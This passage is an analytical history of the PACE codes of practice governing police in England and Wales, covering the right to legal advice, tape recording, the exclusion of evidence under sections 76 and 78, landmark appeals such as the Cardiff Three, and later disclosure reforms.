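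Elwyn-Jones particularly disliked what he called the "three-tier system" of Act, codes and notes. A note to the stop and search code advised officers to use their powers "responsibly and sparingly". He considered this a crucial safeguard for relations between police and public, and asked why it was in a note, where an officer could disregard it without breaching the code. Parts of the codes themselves were vague enough to be notes, such as a provision requiring officers to make every reasonable effort to reduce the embarrassment of a search. He suggested labelling the passages that came from the Act, so that readers could tell law from procedure.

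The Act required officers to record stops and searches so that the public could hold them to account. But he said that the police computer in Suffolk marked a person as suspected after three stops in the county, even if no search had found anything. He wanted the police to destroy such records of innocent people after a time.

Lord Wigoder, a barrister, welcomed the codes but noted that they ran to 97 pages, all of which a young constable would have to know. He asked people not to treat every momentary departure from the text as an outrage.

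Lord Denning, the former Master of the Rolls, thought the worry about the codes' legal status was overdone. He contrasted them with the Highway Code, which courts merely take into account. He read the police codes as having the force of law, because an officer who failed to comply committed a disciplinary offence and could lose his job (Hansard, 1985). The subsection he relied on was removed from the Act in 1999.

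The critics were right that the notes contained some important safeguards, but their broader objection looks weaker. If Parliament had put all 97 pages into the Act, correcting a badly worded caution or notice would have taken another Act, and the government had already lost one police bill to an election.

### One right, from principle to paperwork

The preamble to the Judges' Rules stated that everyone "should be able to communicate and to consult privately with a solicitor". It did not make anyone responsible for telling suspects this, or require a record of their answers.

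The Royal Commission thought that, for the right to legal advice to be effective, a suspect should not have to know about it already, have his own solicitor, or depend on the convenience of the police. An officer should formally tell him about the right and record having done so. If the suspect declined legal advice, the officer should record that too and invite him to sign.

Section 58 turned the principle into a legal right. It requires police to record a suspect's request for a solicitor and when he made it. Only an officer of at least superintendent's rank can authorise a delay, and police must tell the suspect the reason and record it. These limits resemble the Commission's proposals, which allowed delay for reasons such as a risk that someone would destroy evidence, harm a witness or warn other suspects. The Commission had specifically rejected a common argument for keeping solicitors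 out, that they might advise their clients to stay silent.

The custody officer was responsible for the rest of the work. In most forces, responsibility for a suspect already passed from the arresting officer to someone else at the station. The Commission wanted every busy station to give the job to a uniformed officer, of sergeant's rank or higher, who did nothing else. Witnesses objected that a sergeant could hardly stand up to a senior detective. The Commission answered that force orders should forbid anyone to override the custody officer. PACE went further in section 39, which requires the custody officer to refer the matter at once to a superintendent if a more senior officer gives instructions that conflict with the custody officer's decisions.

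The custody record also came from existing police practice. A survey of seven forces for the Commission found that they looked after suspects in broadly the same way, but differed in how they told suspects about their rights and in how much they recorded in one place. As far as the Commission knew, every item it wanted on the new form was already recorded by at least one force. The only change was that all forces would have to record the same items. Much of the system therefore came from the police's own better practices, which the law then made compulsory.

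The current Code C, published as *PACE Code C 2023 (accessible)* (2023), divides the right into a series of small duties:

| Paragraph | Who acts | When | What the officer must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | Custody officer | When the suspect arrives under arrest | Make sure the suspect hears about the right and knows that advice is free |
| 3.5 | Custody officer, or staff acting on his instructions | While booking the suspect in | Ask whether the suspect wants advice now, and ask him to sign the custody record to confirm the answer |
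| 6.5 | Custody officer | When the suspect asks for advice | Act without delay to obtain it |
| 6.5 | The officer dealing with the suspect | When the suspect says no | Mention that he can speak to a solicitor by telephone and, if he still declines, ask why and record any reason |
| 11.2 | Interviewer | Just before an interview starts or restarts | Remind the suspect of the right and record the reminder |

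Paragraph 6.16 also requires police to record any request for advice and what they did about it. A defence lawyer can check each of these duties against the custody record to see whether an entry is missing, which was not possible with the preamble to the Judges' Rules.

Part of the right to legal advice could not be checked on a form. The ban on discouraging a suspect from taking advice depends on what the officer intended, which a missing entry would not reveal. The police also write the custody record themselves, so its accuracy depends on the honesty of the person filling it in. Hardcastle and his co-authors count the changing role of custody officers among several developments that have weakened suspects' position since 1986.

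The right to a solicitor would not have helped a suspect if no solicitor was available at night. The Commission called a right without resources "worthless". It estimated that providing a solicitor throughout interviews would cost about £30 million a year if every suspect in the more serious cases had one, and about £6 million if one in five did. Existing duty solicitor schemes served the courts, and a 1976 survey of 50 of them had found only six that ran around the clock. The Commission therefore asked for a national effort to provide solicitors at all hours, and a 24-hour duty solicitor scheme accompanied the new codes.

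### Tape recording

Besides fearing staged assaults, police officers expected suspects to say less in front of a tape recorder, both about the offence and about other criminals. They also expected defendants to accuse them of tampering with the tapes, and worried that courts might come to regard any unrecorded statement as second-rate.

The Royal Commission considered each of these points. It gave little weight to the complaint that a recorder might keep suspects quiet, because they had a right not to answer questions. Experienced American investigators said that a taped confession was worth far more than anything they lost by recording. Few people could edit a cassette undetectably without expensive equipment, and officers from outside the case could look after the tapes.

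The practical problems worried the Commission more. It suspected that few stations had an interview room quiet enough for a clear recording, and some older stations had no interview rooms at all. Recording every exchange between police and public, including those in the street, would have cost about £24 million in the first year. The Commission therefore limited its plan to police stations and accepted that forces would need time to introduce it. It also declined to make unrecorded evidence inadmissible, but an officer who could have used a recorder and didn't would have to explain why.

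Parliament went further than the Commission, which had settled for recording only summaries and statements. Section 60 refers to recording interviews, and it required the Home Secretary both to issue a code and to make an order compelling the police to record. The recording code was not among the four that reached the Lords in December 1985, when Wigoder predicted that the police would soon be taping most interrogations. The Home Office first ran trials in a few police areas. It issued the code in 1988, and recording became compulsory for the more serious offences from 1992.

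Both sides gained from the gradual approach. Officers could get used to the machines before they had to use them, and the duty in section 60 prevented the Home Office from prolonging the trials and then quietly dropping the idea.

### Revising the codes

The first major revision took effect on 1 April 1991. Researchers working for the Lord Chancellor's Department had found that police often discouraged suspects from seeing a solicitor. Most of the important changes were to Code C. *New PACE Codes of Practice and duty solicitor arrangements* (1991), by the civil liberties group Statewatch, describes the changes.

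Under the first code, police told suspects that they need not ask for a solicitor straight away and could do so later. This was well meant, but many suspects put off the decision and then failed to ask when questioning began. The revised code therefore required police to say that the right to legal advice continued throughout detention, and to remind suspects of it at intervals, including at the start of every interview. Police also had to tell every suspect, aloud and in writing, that the advice was free.

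The Home Office consulted widely on a first draft of the revised codes, laid a second before Parliament in July 1990 and then withdrew it. It consulted again, mainly with the police, before laying a third version in November. Statewatch doubted that this narrower consultation complied with PACE. A late change removed a requirement to remind suspects about legal advice before an intimate search. The codes also grew, from 96 pages in the Home Office's first edition, as listed in one library's catalogue, to 111 in the revised edition of 1991.

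Later revisions have been frequent. The official list, *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) codes of practice*, shows that Code C alone went through seven new versions between 2012 and 2023. The judges had fully rewritten their Rules once in seven decades. There are now nine codes:

| Code | Subject | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| A | Stop and search | 2023 |
| B | Searching premises and seizing property | 2023 |
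| C | Detention, treatment and questioning, except in terrorism cases | 2023 |
| D | Identification | 2023 |
| E | Audio recording of interviews | 2018 |
| F | Video recording of interviews with sound, which is optional | 2018 |
| G | Arrest | 2012 |
| H | Detention, treatment and questioning of terrorism suspects | 2023 |
| I | Detention, treatment and questioning under the National Security Act 2023 | 2023 |

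New Acts seem to have driven many of these changes more than new evidence did. Code G took effect in January 2006 because Parliament had just rewritten the powers of arrest. The latest revision, which took effect on 20 December 2023, updated Codes A, B, C, D and H and created Code I, largely to match new powers over national security suspects and protesters. The Home Office consulted on it for about six weeks that summer, and a Commons committee considered the draft order on 30 November.

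A further revision seems to have stalled. The Home Office's *Consultation on proposed amendments to PACE Codes of Practice A and C* (April 2024) proposed, among other changes, extending the safeguards for strip searches to cases where police remove more than a detainee's outer clothing for reasons other than a search, such as the detainee's welfare. The government promised a response that year. The official list still gives the 2023 versions of both codes as current.

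## What happens when an officer breaks a code?

When an officer breaks a PACE code, a court may refuse to admit the confession or other evidence he obtained, and without it the prosecution may collapse. The breach is not in itself a crime, and the suspect cannot sue the officer for it alone. The codes are therefore enforced indirectly, and the results are uneven. In the first years of the Act, police wrongly refused a solicitor to two robbery suspects, Samuel and Alladice. The Court of Appeal quashed Samuel's conviction but upheld Alladice's.

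### Liability and discipline

Section 67 rules out liability for the breach itself, but an officer may still be liable for what he did. An officer who hits a suspect has committed an assault, and one who holds somebody without legal power can face a claim for false imprisonment. Section 67 also makes the code admissible as evidence in both civil and criminal cases, so a claimant can use it to show how the police should have behaved.

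PACE originally had a more direct sanction as well. Under section 67(8), the subsection Lord Denning relied on, a breach was a disciplinary offence. According to the notes to the amended *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, the Police Act 1996 repealed the subsection from 1 April 1999, the same day new police conduct regulations took effect. Since then, breaking a code has not been a disciplinary offence in itself, and a force that wants to discipline an officer for it has had to show that the officer fell below the general standards for police behaviour. A serious or deliberate breach can easily meet that test, so the change may have made little difference to the worst cases.

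Even when the subsection was in force, it offered the suspect little. Stone (1995) pointed out in *Exclusion of Evidence under Section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act* that if police refused a suspect a solicitor or failed to record an interview, the suspect's only remedy apart from exclusion of the evidence was a formal complaint.

### Confessions under section 76

The strictest rule applies to confessions. Under section 76, the defence can claim that police obtained a confession by oppression, or through something said or done that was likely to make any confession unreliable. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that police did not obtain it in either way. If the prosecution fails, the judge must exclude the confession, even if it may well be true.

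Oppression includes violence, threats of violence and degrading treatment. In *R v Fulling* in 1987, the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Lane, gave the word its dictionary meaning, which covers any "burdensome, harsh, or wrongful" use of authority. He thought oppression would almost always involve some misconduct by the questioner.

A confession can be unreliable even when nobody has misbehaved. In the High Court case *Beeres v Crown Prosecution Service (West Midlands)* (2014), Mr Justice Green gave the example of officers who do not know that a suspect has a mental incapacity. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors, *Confessions, Unfairly Obtained Evidence and Breaches of PACE*, lists more common causes, including hostile questioning, too little rest, the absence of an appropriate adult and a promise of bail. The Royal Commission had seen little point in a code that banned offers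 of bail, but a court can still exclude a confession if an officer makes such an offer.

Green thought the defence needed only some credible evidence, more than trifling, to start this process. The judge then normally holds a hearing without the jury, at which the officers give evidence and the defence can cross-examine them.

Section 76 has one large gap. If a suspect confesses under pressure and says where he hid the stolen goods, the court may exclude the confession but still admit the goods. The prosecution generally cannot tell the jury how the police knew where to look. Even so, section 76 does less to deter an officer who cares more about finding the goods than about using the confession.

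### Unfair evidence under section 78

Section 78 applies to any evidence the prosecution wants to use, including identifications, breath tests and the results of searches. The original *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* allows a court to exclude this evidence if using it would make the case so unfair that the judge should keep it out. The court must consider all the circumstances, including how the police obtained the evidence.

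Section 78 was a late compromise. Lord Scarman led an attempt in the House of Lords to write a stronger exclusion rule into the bill, and the government offered this section instead. In 1987 one appeal judge said that it merely restated the power judges already had, but from *Samuel* onwards the Court of Appeal treated it as a new rule with its own meaning. By the mid-1990s the researcher Mary Hunter had 84 of that court's decisions on it to analyse.

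### Four early cases

Police charged Samuel with burglary, continued to refuse him a solicitor, and interviewed him again. He confessed to a robbery, and a jury convicted him of it. The Court of Appeal held that the police had no power to deny him a solicitor after the burglary charge. The case summary *Regina v Samuel* records that the court called access to a lawyer "one of the most important and fundamental rights of a citizen". The trial judge should have considered excluding the confession under section 78 but had not, and the court quashed the robbery conviction. Nobody had argued that the confession was unreliable. *The right to legal advice* (Clark, 2007) adds that the court found a solicitor would probably have told Samuel to say nothing.

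A few months later that point decided the case of Alladice, who had also confessed to robbery after police wrongly refused him a solicitor. He told the court that he knew he could stay silent, and he had refused to answer some of the questions. The judges concluded that a solicitor would have added nothing. They also saw no sign that the police had acted in bad faith, so they let the confession stand despite the breach.

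Keenan's case, in 1989, concerned note-taking. Police found an offensive weapon in his car and said that he had made statements in interviews showing he knew it was there. They had not kept a proper record of the interviews, apparently because they did not know what the code required. Keenan planned to argue that officers had invented the statements. The trial judge admitted the statements, reasoning that Keenan could give his own version in the witness box. The Court of Appeal disagreed, because Keenan would be at a disadvantage if he stayed silent and would open his own character to attack if he accused the officers of lying. It held that the breaches were "significant and substantial" and quashed the conviction.

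The court developed this test in *Walsh*, another robbery case, decided soon afterwards. Police had refused Walsh a solicitor, had not recorded his interview as the code required, and had given him no chance to read and sign the record they wrote up later. The court said that after a significant and substantial breach, the proceedings had at first sight fallen below Parliament's standard of fairness, but the judge still had to decide whether the unfairness was bad enough to exclude the evidence. According to the summary *Regina v Walsh (Gerald Frederick)*, it made no difference that the officer might have acted in good faith. The court also did not accept that Walsh would have confessed anyway, and the other evidence against him was not enough to uphold the conviction.

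Refusing the suspect a solicitor lost the police a conviction in *Samuel* and *Walsh* but not in *Alladice*. The difference lay mostly in what the court thought the suspect would have done with legal advice. An officer at the station cannot know in advance what a court will think. A cautious officer will let the solicitor in, but one facing a suspect with a long record may expect the courts to excuse a refusal.

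Stone expected courts to exclude evidence less often after 1994, when Parliament let them draw conclusions from a suspect's silence. He reasoned that solicitors would advise silence less often, so denying a suspect a solicitor would less often change the result. That is plausible, but the new law also gave suspects more reason to want advice, because it made choosing whether to answer harder. Twenty years later, Green still described access to a solicitor as a right that the courts "guard jealously".

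### Tricks and minor breaches

A court can exclude evidence even when no officer has broken a code. In *Mason*, the police had no evidence connecting an arson suspect with the fire. They falsely told him and his solicitor that they had found his fingerprints on glass from a bottle of inflammable liquid, and he confessed. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction.

This partly filled a gap in the codes, which did not forbid officers to bluff. But judges have tolerated other tricks. In 1993 the Court of Appeal approved a ruse in which a custody officer pretended to overrule the investigators by putting two suspects in the same cell. The investigators had bugged the cell, and the two men incriminated themselves. Stone concluded that the lie to the solicitor had mattered most in *Mason*.

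Courts are stricter when officers knowingly exceed their powers. Officers followed a driver named Matto onto his driveway and demanded a breath test, though they knew they had no power to do so there. They told him he could sue if the arrest was wrongful. The test was positive and nobody doubted its accuracy, but the court quashed his conviction because the officers had knowingly acted unlawfully.

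By contrast, breaches of the rules on meals and breaks will rarely be enough on their own to get evidence excluded. The Royal Commission had favoured rules of this kind because anyone could see whether an officer had kept them, but they were among the rules an officer could break with the least risk to his case.

Judges have continued to say, as Lord Diplock did before PACE, that they do not exclude evidence in order to discipline the police. In 1994 the Lord Chief Justice, Lord Taylor, said there were "other procedures for doing that". Stone compared the courts to a referee who stops one side profiting from a foul but overlooks fouls that gain it nothing. This approach explains *Alladice*, but it makes the penalty depend on the effect of a breach and only partly on how badly the officer behaved.

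### Who finds the breach

A court can act only on a breach that somebody has noticed. The defence solicitor is usually best placed to notice one, because he can inspect the custody record at the station and sit in on the interview. Outside the case, volunteers called independent custody visitors arrive at police stations unannounced and talk to detainees. Lord Scarman recommended such visits after the Brixton riots. Inspectors of constabulary examine how each force runs its cells, and the Independent Office for Police Conduct oversees the complaints system and investigates the most serious cases.

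| Source | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Defence solicitor | Missing entries, improper questions, a client unfit for interview | Sees little if the police keep him out or the suspect declines advice |
| Custody record | Times of arrival, rest and interview, and requests for a solicitor | The police write it |
| Recordings | What each side said, and how the suspect looked and sounded | Miss conversations in cars, corridors and cells |
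| Custody visitors | Poor conditions and detainees' complaints | Do not sit in on interviews |
| Inspectors | Patterns across many custody records | Visit each force only every few years |
| Complaints body | Serious misconduct and deaths in custody | Leaves most complaints to the forces themselves |

The custody record can be evidence against the police even though they write it. In a 1994 case that Clark describes, a young man named Franklin declined a solicitor, then asked officers to tell his father about the arrest so that his father would find him one. His father telephoned the station and sent a solicitor. Officers turned the solicitor away and interviewed Franklin twice more without telling him the solicitor had come. They hadn't told him about his father's call either, but someone had noted it in the custody record. The Court of Appeal held that the trial judge had been wrong in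 how he decided to admit the interviews, but it upheld the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming.

Records can also support the police. Anita Beeres, arrested in 2012 for allegedly hitting her partner with a baseball bat, said she had been "quite drunk" in custody and had not had enough rest before she confessed. The trial judge watched the CCTV of her arrival, which did not fit her account. The custody record showed that she arrived at about four in the morning, gave her fingerprints before six and started her interview at 9.55. The judge admitted the confession, which was almost the whole case against her.

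When police fail to record an interview properly, doubt about what happened can count against them. Delaney, who was 18 and had a low IQ, first denied an indecent assault and later admitted it. Officers accepted that they had played down the seriousness of the offence, but he said they had put more pressure on him than that. They did not write up the interview until the next day. According to the summary *Regina v Delaney*, the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction because it was impossible to settle what had happened without a record made at the time. *Undercover evidence and confession inadmissible*, a 1992 law report in The Independent, describes a case in which police relied on an alleged confession made after they had switched off the tape recorder. The suspect denied making it, and the Court of Appeal ruled it inadmissible.

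### Investigators outside the police

Section 67(9) of the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984* also requires people other than police officers to have regard to the relevant parts of a code if they are "charged with the duty of investigating offences or charging offenders". The Fraud Advisory Panel's guide to the Act lists Serious Fraud Office staff, tax officers, trading standards officers, RSPCA inspectors and store detectives among those covered. The section also covered the Post Office's investigators, whose treatment of sub-postmasters later became a national scandal.

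The duty to investigate does not have to come from a statute. In 1993 the High Court held in *Joy v Federation Against Copyright Theft* that a trade body's private investigators had to follow the codes when they suspected a crime. A month later, in *Regina v Bayliss*, the Court of Appeal held that a store detective could be covered too, depending on the facts and particularly on his contract with his employer.

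Courts do not automatically exclude evidence when investigators outside the police breach a code, just as they don't when police officers do. In 1995, two brothers who ran a clothing business told tax inspectors that their accounts were complete. The inspectors suspected serious fraud but did not caution the brothers or tape the interview. The LCCSA's *R v (1) Sewa Singh Gill (2) Paramjit Singh Gill* (2003), a case note from a London solicitors' association, reports that the Court of Appeal found a significant breach of Code C but let the convictions stand. The prosecution had presented the brothers' answers as lies, and the judges thought the code existed to stop people from making admissions against their will, not to stop them from lying.

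Section 76 applies no matter who does the questioning. In 2006 two employees of a private agency interviewed a Windsor pharmacist, Bhavna Dhorajiwala, in a small room at her shop. They suspected her of taking money from the till. She asked what the worst outcome could be, and one of them answered "prison". She admitted taking money and handed over £1,031 in cash. The only record was a handwritten note. She later said that the employees had blocked her way out and that she had signed the note to get away.

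In *R v Dhorajiwala* (2010), the Court of Appeal declined to say whether the codes bound the agency, because the trial judge had seen no evidence of the terms on which the pharmacy had hired it. Instead, the court relied on section 76 to quash the conviction. The trial judge had ruled on the confession without hearing any witnesses, so the prosecution could not have proved that the agency had obtained it properly.

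### Does exclusion make investigators comply?

The main criticism of exclusion is that it matters only when a defendant contests the evidence at trial. Most defendants plead guilty, as they did under the Judges' Rules. A defendant who doesn't raise the breach at trial may also find it hard to do so later. In the LCCSA's *R v Clovis Lloyd Gerald* (1998), the Court of Appeal said it could not tell, ten years later, whether police had wrongly denied a suspect a solicitor, because nobody had challenged the interviews at the time.

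Even a defendant who goes back to court may not succeed at the first attempt. In one judgment published by The National Archives, police had refused a man a solicitor, and the key evidence against him was admissions that the prosecution said he had made to them. The Court of Appeal rejected an application from him in December 1999. It acknowledged serious breaches of the Act only after an independent body, the Criminal Cases Review Commission, sent the case back.

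Defenders of exclusion reply that it gives investigators their own reason to comply, because a detective who wants a conviction needs a confession that will survive a challenge. Prosecutors also check for breaches well before the trial. The Crown Prosecution Service tells its lawyers to look for them when they review a case and, if necessary, to ask the police to explain them. If a court would probably exclude the evidence, the prosecutor must consider whether there is still a realistic prospect of conviction without it, so a breach can end a case before a judge hears it.

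Good records also protect honest officers. As Lord Lane said in *Regina v Canale*, a note made at the time protects an officer from the claim that he obtained a confession through improper promises.

The reply is convincing where the police need the evidence and expect a competent defence lawyer to examine how they got it. It is much weaker where they have plenty of other evidence, as with Franklin, or where they expect a guilty plea. It fails altogether where they do not intend to prosecute. An officer who stops and searches an innocent person without good reason finds nothing, so there is no evidence for a court to exclude.

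## Did the statutory codes change what police did?

The codes changed police behaviour most where they required something an outsider could check later. Within 15 months of PACE coming into force, about a quarter of suspects were asking for a solicitor, compared with fewer than one in ten before, and the police had almost stopped openly refusing these requests. But officers found less obvious ways to keep solicitors out, and detectives were slower to change how they questioned suspects. Some of the worst later failures involved evidence that investigators never looked for or never handed over.

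### Asking for a solicitor

The first official figures came from a Home Office study of more than 5,500 people detained in ten force areas in March 1987. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1989), 25 per cent asked for a solicitor, 16 per cent saw one and another 5 per cent spoke to one by telephone. Police delayed access in only about 1 per cent of cases, whereas a few years earlier Softley had found them refusing a third of requests. Brown (1989), in *P.A.C.E. and the Right to Legal Advice*, wrote that once a suspect had asked for advice, officers now had little opportunity to question him until he received it.

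Andrew Sanders and three colleagues then studied ten police stations in 1988 for the Lord Chancellor's Department. According to Statewatch, the police used at least one "ploy" to put the suspect off asking for a solicitor in two-fifths of the cases they observed. An officer might tell a suspect that he hardly needed a solicitor, or that asking for one would keep him in custody longer. About one request in ten did not even lead to a first telephone call. So the police had moved from openly refusing requests in the 1970s to discouraging them, which leaves much less trace on a custody record.

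It is less clear how well the ploys worked. Pleasence and colleagues cite a later study in which suspects who met a single ploy asked for a solicitor more often than other suspects. The rate was lower only among those who met two or more. Perhaps officers tried hardest with the people who already seemed likely to ask. Solicitors were also part of the problem, since many advised by telephone and did not attend even when the police were about to interview their client.

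The 1991 revision of Code C is the best test of whether a change in the wording could change what happened. The share of suspects requesting legal advice had been about 25 per cent since 1987. *Changing the Code* (Brown, Ellis and Larcombe, 1992) studied 12 stations before and after the revision and found that the rate there rose from 24 to 32 per cent. New arrangements for duty solicitors took effect on the same day as the revised code, and the figures cannot separate the two. The code probably explains more of the rise, because the new arrangements concerned the supply of solicitors more than what the police told suspects. *Revised Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 (PACE) Codes of Practice* (Brown, 1993) drew on 1,600 hours of observation in custody areas, interviews with 550 suspects and 10,000 custody records. It found that suspects knew more about their rights because officers explained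 them better, but that in many cases officers left something out, particularly that the advice was free and private.

By 1997 there was enough research for a 301-page Home Office review, Brown's *PACE (Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984) Ten years On*. The main surveys, most of them collected by Pleasence and colleagues, give this picture:

| Period | Asked for a solicitor | Consulted one | Stations studied |
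|---|---|---|---|
| Before PACE | Under 10% | Under 10% | Various |
| 1987 | 25% | 21% | 32 |
| 1988 | 25% | 19% | 10 |
| 1990 | 24% | 18% | 12 |
| 1991 | 32% | 25% | 12 |
| 1993–94 | 37% | 32% | 10 |
| 1995–96 | 40% | 34% | 25 |
| 2009 | 45% | 36% | 44 |

The last row comes from 30,921 custody records, except for the consultation figure, which comes from Kemp, in *PACE the real world*. The studies used different stations and methods, so small differences between rows mean little. The overall rise is too large to dismiss, but even in 2009 most detainees did not ask for free legal advice. Some had good reason, because a solicitor can do little for a person who faces a minor charge and wants to go home.

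### Questioning in Brighton

Researchers found it harder to measure what happened once an interview began. The psychologist Barrie Irving had watched detectives at Brighton question suspects in 1979, before PACE. *Regulating Custodial Interviews* (Irving and McKenzie, 1988) describes a plan to repeat the study at the same station in 1986 and 1987 to show what the Act had changed.

In 1986 McKenzie and Irving observed 68 interviews in Brighton, where detectives had no tape recorder and had to write down each interview by hand as it happened. They concluded in *Police Interrogation* (1987) that writing broke up the rhythm of talk and silence on which a skilled interviewer relied, and made officers miss how the suspect was behaving. Officers disliked the task so much that they cut interviews short and learned less. Only novice offenders were now likely to volunteer anything incriminating.

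McKenzie and Irving treated this mainly as a loss of skill. Some of it may have been a gain, because the techniques that draw admissions from guilty suspects can also draw them from innocent ones, and counting admissions does not separate the true from the false. The study covered only one station in the first year of a new system, but it shows that a record-keeping rule that did not mention tactics could change questioning within months. Tape recording later relieved officers of the writing and removed whatever restraint the writing had imposed.

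### The Cardiff Three

In December 1988, detectives in Cardiff tape-recorded their questioning of Stephen Miller about the murder of his girlfriend, Lynette White, who had been stabbed at least 50 times that February. Scientists had found blood at the scene that probably came from the killer, but it did not match Miller or any of the four other men charged with him.

The Court of Appeal's judgment (1992) describes Miller's interviews, which lasted about 13 hours over five days and filled 19 tapes. The police kept his solicitor out of the first two interviews, but he attended all the rest. Two pairs of detectives questioned Miller, one confrontational and the other milder. Miller, who had an IQ of 75, cried for long periods and denied involvement more than 300 times. On tape 7 the confrontational pair shouted at him what they wanted him to say. Within an hour the milder pair had persuaded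 him that he might have been at the flat and forgotten it because of drugs. By the last tape he appeared to have admitted stabbing the victim.

In November 1990 a jury convicted Miller, Yusef Abdullahi and Anthony Paris of murder and acquitted the other two defendants. Two years later the Court of Appeal listened to tape 7. The judges were "horrified", found the questioning oppressive under section 76, and quashed all three convictions. According to Horwell's *Mouncher Investigation Report* (2017), an official inquiry into a later stage of the case, DNA evidence led police to Jeffrey Gafoor in 2003, and he pleaded guilty and said he had acted alone.

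PACE had given Miller most of the protections that the Confait suspects lacked, but the people responsible for them let him down. His solicitor did not intervene during the shouting and later agreed that he should have. On the last tape, the solicitor asked to speak to Miller privately. The detectives promised to tell the custody officer but never did. The trial judge heard tape 7 only up to page 17 of the transcript, but the bullying began on page 20. Nobody explained to the appeal judges why the playback had stopped there.

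Lord Taylor, the Lord Chief Justice, blamed a combination of "human errors" and saw no flaw in the Act. He pointed out that the tapes and the record of timings had allowed his court to review what happened. Without them, the appeal would have come down to Miller's word against the detectives'. But recording the interviews did not restrain the officers, who knew that the tape was running. The evidence sat on the tapes for four years until somebody with authority listened to all of it. The solicitor was there to protect Miller but may even have made matters worse by staying silent, since the court assumed that the officers had taken this as a sign that they could carry on.

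Lord Taylor sent copies of tape 7 to the Chief Inspector of Constabulary, the Director of Public Prosecutions and a new Royal Commission. Statewatch's *Cardiff Three vindicated* reports that South Wales Police announced no disciplinary action against the interviewers. Legal advice at police stations changed more. Trainers began using the tape with police station advisers, and the Legal Aid Board decided to pay only for advisers who were formally accredited or seeking accreditation, according to The Independent.

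In 1993 interview tapes helped prevent a conviction. George Heron had confessed to killing a seven-year-old girl in Sunderland after repeatedly denying it. The trial judge excluded the confession after hearing the tapes, and the jury acquitted him. Thirty years later another jury convicted a different man of the murder.

### When do rules change practice?

The Cardiff interviews fit the argument of *The Case for the Prosecution* (1991), in which Mike McConville, Andrew Sanders and Roger Leng argued that the police construct cases more than they discover them, and that PACE mostly gave legal cover to what officers already did. For example, the Act requires a custody officer to decide whether holding a suspect without charge is necessary. Researchers found that custody officers authorised detention almost as a matter of routine, so the requirement added an entry to the form but rarely changed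 whether the suspect was held.

They made a similar argument about questioning, where an interviewer can ask a question that already contains the legal conclusion and invite the suspect to agree with it. Dixon (2017), in *Interrogation law and practice in common law jurisdictions*, gives an example from the Heron interviews, in which a detective told Heron that the way he had struck the girl showed "a clear intention on your part to kill her". No code forbade this. The wording matters because intention is part of the definition of murder.

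The criminologist David Dixon accepts much of this description but not the conclusion that law can do little about it. In *Legal Regulation of Policing* (Dixon, 2005), he argues that the effect of a rule depends on what kind of law it is, what kind of policing it addresses, and the political setting. Legal change also needs training and a change in what officers value. Dixon observes that judges became stricter about interrogation after PACE partly because the Act set out clearly what they should expect of the police. But they also needed the shock of discovering how the police had behaved.

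Dixon's best example is PEACE (prepare, engage, account, close and evaluate), an interviewing method that police officers and academics developed in the 1990s. Officers using the older method started from a theory of the crime and pressed the suspect to confirm it. Under PEACE, they ask open questions, listen to the whole account and then test it against the other evidence. Officers had a practical reason to adopt it, since the old style had produced convictions that were overturned on appeal and left the real offenders free. Dixon concedes that many officers do not follow the full method. He thinks it matters more that they learned to ask clear questions and treat suspects decently, and that young detectives now had different colleagues to admire.

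Dixon is more convincing about legal advice. The proportion of suspects requesting it more than doubled once PACE was in force, which should not have happened if the codes merely legitimised existing practice. It rose again after the 1991 revision, though the new duty solicitor arrangements may account for part of that second rise. McConville and his colleagues are more convincing about decisions that leave an officer wide discretion, such as whether detention is necessary, because the officer can satisfy the rule by writing down the expected answer. Dixon warns that recordings can mislead in a similar way. If police record only a rehearsed confession, the recording makes the admission more credible without showing how they obtained it.

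### The second round of reform

Older cases had led to the Royal Commission to which Lord Taylor sent the tape. In 1989 the Court of Appeal freed the Guildford Four after investigators found typed interview notes, with handwritten corrections, that cast doubt on notes the police said they had made during the interviews. The court freed the Birmingham Six in March 1991, after new tests had discredited both police notes and the scientific evidence that the men had handled explosives. Judith Ward, convicted in 1974 of bombing a coach carrying soldiers and their families, won her appeal in 1992. Government scientists had held back test results that would have helped her.

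All of these defendants had gone to prison before PACE, so their cases were not evidence that the codes had failed, though they did show how long the system could take to correct itself. The Home Secretary announced the Royal Commission on Criminal Justice on the day the Birmingham Six walked free. The commission, chaired by the sociologist Viscount Runciman, reported in July 1993.

The Runciman Commission's most lasting proposal was an independent body to reopen old cases. Until then, a prisoner who had lost his appeal needed the Home Secretary to send the case back to court, as Roy Jenkins did with the Confait convictions after Christopher Price persuaded him. Parliament created the new body, the Criminal Cases Review Commission, in 1995, and it began work in 1997. It can investigate a case itself and refer it to the Court of Appeal, but only the court can quash a conviction.

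Disclosure, meaning what the prosecution must show the defence, was more contentious. The judgment in Ward's case set a wide duty, and the police complained that it buried them in paperwork. The Runciman Commission sympathised. The Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996 narrowed the duty and provided for a new statutory code, separate from the PACE codes. As the system now works, it has four steps:

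1. Investigators must follow all reasonable lines of inquiry, including those that point away from the suspect.
2. They must record and keep any material that may be relevant.
3. A disclosure officer, who may be one of the investigators, lists the material that the prosecution does not plan to use and draws the prosecutor's attention to anything that might weaken the case.
4. The prosecutor gives the defence whatever might reasonably undermine the prosecution or help the accused.

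The police carry out the first three steps, on which everything else depends. A defence lawyer can spot a gap in a custody record, but has no similar way to tell that a document is missing from the list of unused material, or that a vague entry on it conceals something important. Breaking the disclosure code has much the same legal consequences as breaking a PACE code.

### Evidence the defence never saw

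The Cardiff case went wrong a second time over disclosure. In 2009 prosecutors charged 13 police officers over the original investigation, alleging that they had manipulated and fabricated evidence against five innocent men. The trial of the first eight officers began in July 2011. That November the judge ordered the prosecution to produce certain documents, and nobody could find them. Prosecutors came to believe that the senior investigating officer had ordered the documents destroyed, and they abandoned the case.

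Seven weeks later he found the documents in his office. Horwell concluded that bad management and confusion had caused the collapse, not bad faith, and that the trial would have failed anyway because disclosure was so poor. His report opens with a remark by a detective chief superintendent who had foreseen the problem: "The only way this case will fail is through disclosure." Horwell made 17 recommendations but thought the mindset and experience of the people doing the work mattered more than any manual.

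In July 2017, the same month as his report, the inspectorates of the police and the Crown Prosecution Service published a joint study of ordinary Crown Court cases. They found that police lists of unused material were routinely poor, and that officers rarely alerted prosecutors to evidence that might help the defence.

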